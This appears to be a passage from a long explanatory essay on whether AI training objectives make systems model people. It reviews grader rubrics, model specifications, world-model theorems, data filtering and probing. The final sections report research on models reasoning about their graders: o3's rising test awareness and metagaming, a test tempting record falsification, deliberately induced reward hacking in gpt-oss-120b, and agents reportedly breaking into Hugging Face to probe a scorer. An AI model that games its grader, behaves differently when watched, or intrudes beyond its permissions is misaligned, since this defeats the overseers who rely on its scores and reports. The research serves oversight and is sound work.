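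They also found a way to detect the problem without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. If training works, the model learns the rubric's criteria and this difference shrinks. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the grader's own scores kept rising. Developers could stop training at that point. The model wasn't rewarded for reducing the difference, so the measure has some use as an independent audit, but it would lose that independence if someone added it to the objective.

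A better grader didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something. A model can satisfy more of them by making more claims, and few criteria penalise wrong claims. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. All of the judges were language models, though the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

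This is the omission problem again. The written list left something out, and an overall judgement revealed it. If the designers added that judgement to the reward, they could no longer use it to find the next omission.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Some AI developers write general principles for all of a model's behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In one training method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the results. People can read the principles before training. But a principle such as "assume best intentions", like the instruction to answer as a considerate doctor would, works only on a system that has already learned a lot about people. Most of the information about people is therefore in the model that interprets the document.

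In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how much model specs leave open. They had language models write requests in which two values conflict, drawing on a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had shown in real conversations. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and a judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. Out of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models.

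Zhang and colleagues then asked three language models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own specification. In a random sample, all five answers failed or were unclear for 1.1 per cent of requests. This rose to 5.1 per cent where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and to 9.7 per cent in the range with the most disagreement. Some of these requests revealed contradictions in the specification. For example, if a user asks for information that could serve research or cause harm, refusing fails to assume good intentions, but answering may break a safety rule.

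For other requests, the specification was not detailed enough. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, but the judges found that all of them complied with the specification. Training a model only to comply would therefore not favour the more helpful answer.

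The judges often disagreed about what the specification meant. One objected to 48.1 per cent of 5,000 answers, while the other two objected to 35.5 and 36.5 per cent. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy, but as Zhang and colleagues read it, it doesn't settle whether an omission can break that rule. Two developers could therefore train on the same text with different judges and get different objectives.

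These percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to create conflicts. Some of the disagreement could come from careless judging, although they checked examples and attributed most of it to different interpretations. They could trace a bad result to two principles, and OpenAI could then change either one. A reward model has to resolve the same conflicts, but it gives each answer a single number, so nobody can see which value took priority.

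Spizzirri doubts that rewriting would help for long. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict, and a higher rule for resolving such conflicts would be just as disputable. The meanings of words also change as AI systems become more capable. "Transparency" might once have meant giving a clear explanation, but a model can now give a clear explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Spizzirri concludes that no written or learned statement of values can by itself keep very capable systems aligned in new situations, but accepts that such statements are useful in practice. This may be right for a general assistant, but it is much less of a worry for a narrow objective such as predicting protein structures, where the meaning of a distance between two atoms won't change.

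Designers can also reduce how much a model has to interpret by considering each requirement separately. The checklist researchers had a program count the letters or keywords in an answer and left the other criteria to a language model. The laboratory robot's designers could do the same with the goal of keeping the technician uninjured. A sensor can enforce a written limit on how hard the robot may press against her without predicting what anyone would say, but that limit doesn't protect her from acid. A model that watches video of the laboratory and judges whether she is in danger might notice the acid and other unlisted hazards. But if the robot trains on that model's judgments, it may learn to look safe on video, which would make the same recordings less reliable for a safety inspector.

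## Checking whether the trained system models people anyway

Suppose the laboratory robot's designers drop the video model and reward the robot only for accurate measurements, with a sensor to limit how hard it presses. The objective no longer involves predicting anyone's judgement, but the robot may still learn about the technician. If it contains a language model, it has already learned a lot about people from the text they wrote. Its task may also depend on her, since it can deliver samples faster if it predicts when she will step aside. Training also favours whatever raises the score, which can include working out how the scoring works. If people designed the scoring or do it themselves, that involves learning about them.

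### When a task requires a model of people

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. They assume a world with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, never acts at random, and can get from any state to any other.

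Its goals are sequences such as "reach the storeroom, then the lift", and a goal can offer alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

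√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value at a depth of 101 and within about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot knocks on an office door, which someone opens 30 per cent of the time. We tell it to knock 100 times and give it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and have the door open at most k times, or turn right first and have it open more than k times. A competent robot picks the more likely option, so it turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. It switches when k is close to 30, so we can estimate the probability from the robot's choices alone. The robot's policy, the rule that turns situations and goals into actions, must therefore contain that information.

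This robot has learned something about people, because a person opens the door. But the proof recovers each probability from goals that depend on it. If an agent is competent only at goals inside a sealed chemical reactor, the theorem gives no reason to think it knows how office workers behave. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent that could achieve any goal in a world with people would have to model them, since some goals would depend on what people do.

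The theorem also guarantees only that the robot has a record of what people do. Knowing that a door opens 30 per cent of the time does little to help it deceive the person behind the door. But if the states include what the robot says and how people reply, the same argument implies that the robot must predict their replies, which is much closer to what it would need to know to manipulate them.

The result has other limits. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals must all be met immediately after its first action need not contain such a model. Even agents with longer goals can fail to model rare events. The result shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the method may work on less competent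 agents than the proof assumes.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their world, provided δ is below 1/2. When the world is partly hidden, a goal about its true state can require knowledge of things the agent never sees, but a goal about the agent's observations may not. For example, a heating controller scored on thermometer readings could treat people opening windows as random changes in temperature, though it might control the heating better if it learned their office hours. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long, because the proof uses a strategy of wandering at random until the agent reaches the right state.

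### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

Garrabrant's 2021 argument for avoiding human models is based on the concern that someone inspecting a system can't tell whether it is modelling people or manipulating them. He also believed that a system that models people might start manipulating them, but he didn't base his argument on that. He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish very advanced thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one modelling the overseer for legitimate reasons.

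If an inspector finds that a system designing transistors has begun to represent what its engineers believe, the inspector has a good reason to stop it, because transistor design doesn't require this. But a system that teaches students about transistors has to represent their beliefs all the time. The inspector would have to judge what each representation is for, because a clear explanation and a misleading one can both start from what the student already believes.

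In the 2019 comments, Garrabrant described this as drawing a boundary with all the dangerous behaviour outside it and enough useful behaviour inside. He accepted that a lot of harmless thinking about people would also fall outside. His argument therefore differs from the one about independent audits, which concerns how much a person's approval of the output is worth. His would apply even to a system that had never been trained on anyone's approval.

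Shah agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their work is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. Overseers can study the concepts a network has learned, train it on deliberately difficult cases, and check what it would have done in other circumstances. If these methods become good enough for overseers to recognise manipulation directly, Garrabrant's boundary would exclude useful work for little benefit.

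Garrabrant had rejected mutual information as the test of whether a system models people, but he expected a practical check to look for something similar. Mutual information is a poor test because a system that knows how magnets behave shares that knowledge with every physicist, but may contain nothing about physicists. Hobson suggested counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant tentatively called the missing concept "logical mutual information".

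The usual definition of mutual information also requires a quantity that could have turned out differently. If a person uses a fair coin flip to choose which of two switches to press, and a system's output always matches the choice, the output and the choice share 1 bit. But researchers can't rerun training in worlds where human nature is different. If they treat human nature as a fixed fact with only one possible value, it shares 0 bits with everything, including a system that models people perfectly.

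### Systems that start learning about people later

A system that knows nothing about people today may have reasons to learn about them later. Shah accepted in 2021 that a science system somewhat more capable than people would probably be less risky if it didn't know about them, because it couldn't successfully deceive them. He was much more afraid of a far more capable version. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. It could also learn quickly. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also suggests that such a system would model people, because its goals would depend on them if it pursued resources they control. Shah hoped that a system trained with human oversight would by then be trying to help, but the science system would not have had that training.

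Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever, since human values have to shape the future at some point. He saw the approach as a way to postpone the problem, and Shah didn't object to that. They also agreed that a system barred from thinking about people should probably not reason about agents in general either. Garrabrant wasn't sure that very powerful systems could do without such reasoning.

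In *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a design that would enforce such a restriction. A "genie" is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user, and a behaviorist genie may model minds only with an approved class of simple models. The entry compares this approach to that of psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who described what people did without discussing what went on in their heads. Under this rule, the office robot could record how often the door opens but couldn't model why someone ignores a knock. The restriction is also meant to keep the AI from running models of people so detailed that the models could suffer.

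The designers could build a system that detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. They could also use algorithms they fully understand and limit what the system can learn. Either way, according to Arbital, they may need to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things humans partly affect, which in a city means almost everything.

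People could approve each new subject before the system models it, but this might require many reviewers. In an example on Arbital, the system proposes a new subject every second, which would be 86,400 requests a day. If each took a minute to check, the work would require 180 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, all of whom would need to stay alert.

An unsigned commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of performance. The commenter adds that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it models people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway. The performance objection is strong for a general assistant but weak for a reactor controller, which loses little by not modelling minds. The second objection is a good reason not to make ignorance of people the only safeguard, but a weaker reason to give a system knowledge it doesn't need.

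### Hiding information about people

In 2021, Christiano considered hiding information about people from a question-answering system to encourage it to answer honestly. If people mark the system's answers during training, it can get good marks either by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say, as long as that person knows the right answer. Prediction may be easier to learn if the system already has a model of people that it can reuse. Without any information about people, the system might have to answer honestly.

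Christiano decided this probably wasn't a good approach. The environment would reveal some information anyway, because anything people make contains clues about how they think. Revealing a little might be harmless, but he was uncomfortable with a moderate amount. The training answers would also show how people describe the world, which might be enough for the system to learn to imitate their descriptions. More generally, he distrusted any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inference. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training well, though he was willing to reconsider if those failed.

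His objections are strongest for a system that people question and grade. The designers of a protein-structure predictor don't have to hide much from it, because the secrecy Christiano worried about is necessary only when the data or the feedback would otherwise be full of information about people.

### Removing subjects from the training data

Controlling the training data is the most direct way to limit what a system knows, and recent experiments show that it can work for a well-defined subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data from which text about biology that could be used to cause harm had been removed. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted further training intended to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text (about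 3,000 books at 100,000 tokens each).

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether developers could make knowledge even harder to restore. They filtered out medical text, then alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. Removing knowledge after pre-training worked less well, because further training can quickly bring it back.

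These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a system to stay ignorant of something, but people are much harder to remove from training data than dangerous biology. Suppose developers have a trillion tokens of text and a filter that removes 99 per cent of the text about an unwanted subject and nothing else. If 1 per cent of the text is about that subject, about 990 billion tokens remain, and about 0.01 per cent of them are about it. If the subject is people and 90 per cent of the text is about them, only 109 billion tokens remain, and about 8 per cent of those are still about people. The rest would still have been written by people, and their choice of examples and order of explanation reveal something about how people think.

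The experiments also measured resistance to deliberate retraining. Shah worried about a system that studies people for its own purposes, and nobody knows whether filtering would slow that down as much. Designers are more likely to keep knowledge of people out of a system if they start with data that never contained much of it, such as laboratory measurements, games or the computer-generated bytes that Cowsik and colleagues used. They can check a list of data sources before training, which is easier than searching a finished network for what it has learned.

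### Looking inside the system

Researchers can search a trained network for a concept using a small classifier called a probe. They record the network's internal activity on examples that do and don't involve the concept, then train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new examples, the activity contains information about the concept. To see whether the network uses that information, researchers can alter the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

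A positive result can be misleading because the knowledge may be in the probe rather than the network. For example, if a network stores an office's hourly temperatures, a powerful probe could infer from them when the staff come and go, even if the network doesn't represent staff. Richens and colleagues mention this ambiguity as a weakness of methods that use human-labelled examples. Using a simple probe reduces the problem but may miss knowledge that the network stores in a complicated form.

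Probes are also awkward for proving that something is absent. To train a probe to detect when a system is modelling people, researchers need examples of the system doing so, and a physics system that has never modelled people can't provide them. A probe is more useful when the concept is known to occur. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled.

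An auditor could check for a model of people without access to the network by using the method Richens and colleagues used to recover world models. The auditor would give the system goals that depend on what people do and see whether its choices reflect their habits. So far, the method has worked only in tiny artificial worlds. It can also underestimate what a system has learned. For example, a robot that plans badly might turn the wrong way even though it has learned exactly how often the door opens.

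### Models that reason about their graders

The clearest evidence that training can encourage reasoning about oversight comes from OpenAI's o3. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The researchers looked for "metagaming" in the reasoning o3 wrote before answering. They use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation described in the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might reason about what a hidden test will check.

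Metagaming became more common during this training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. The share of answers in which o3 said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in those tests, although it hadn't trained on the tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed about the same.

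Later training, which included alignment training, had very different effects on different tests.

| Test | Metagaming late in ability training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Records that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

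In the last test, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing this reasoning down. Reading what a model writes is therefore a useful check, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. The researchers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies from ordinary use.

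The critical essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the definition. It argues that any capable language model will consider what real process might have produced the text it receives. This is a fair objection to treating every such thought as a warning sign. It also suggests that designers can't expect a capable language model to ignore where its tasks come from, even if the objective never mentions their source.

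Højmark and colleagues developed a test that doesn't rely on a model's stated reasons. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described graders who reward compact Python loops and developers who prefer ordinary ones, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of writing compact loops minus the second's, so rates of 80 and 30 per cent would give a gap of 50 points. A model that followed the developers' preferences would have a negative gap.

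The gap generally grew between early and late versions of o3 from the same stage of training, while differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it reward hacking. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model trained the same way changed much less, which matched its trainers' impression of how much reward hacking it had learned.

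Evidence of interest in scoring also comes from outside these tests. In August 2026, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

A system that studies its grader may be modelling people, depending on the grader. If the grader is a reward model, the system is studying a prediction of human approval. If the grader is a set of software tests, the system may learn what a particular group of developers tends to check, as when GPT-5.2 inferred an unstated requirement from a project's release notes. A theorem prover rewarded only by Lean's kernel could study its grader just as closely, but it would learn about Lean and its bugs and very little about the people who wrote Lean.
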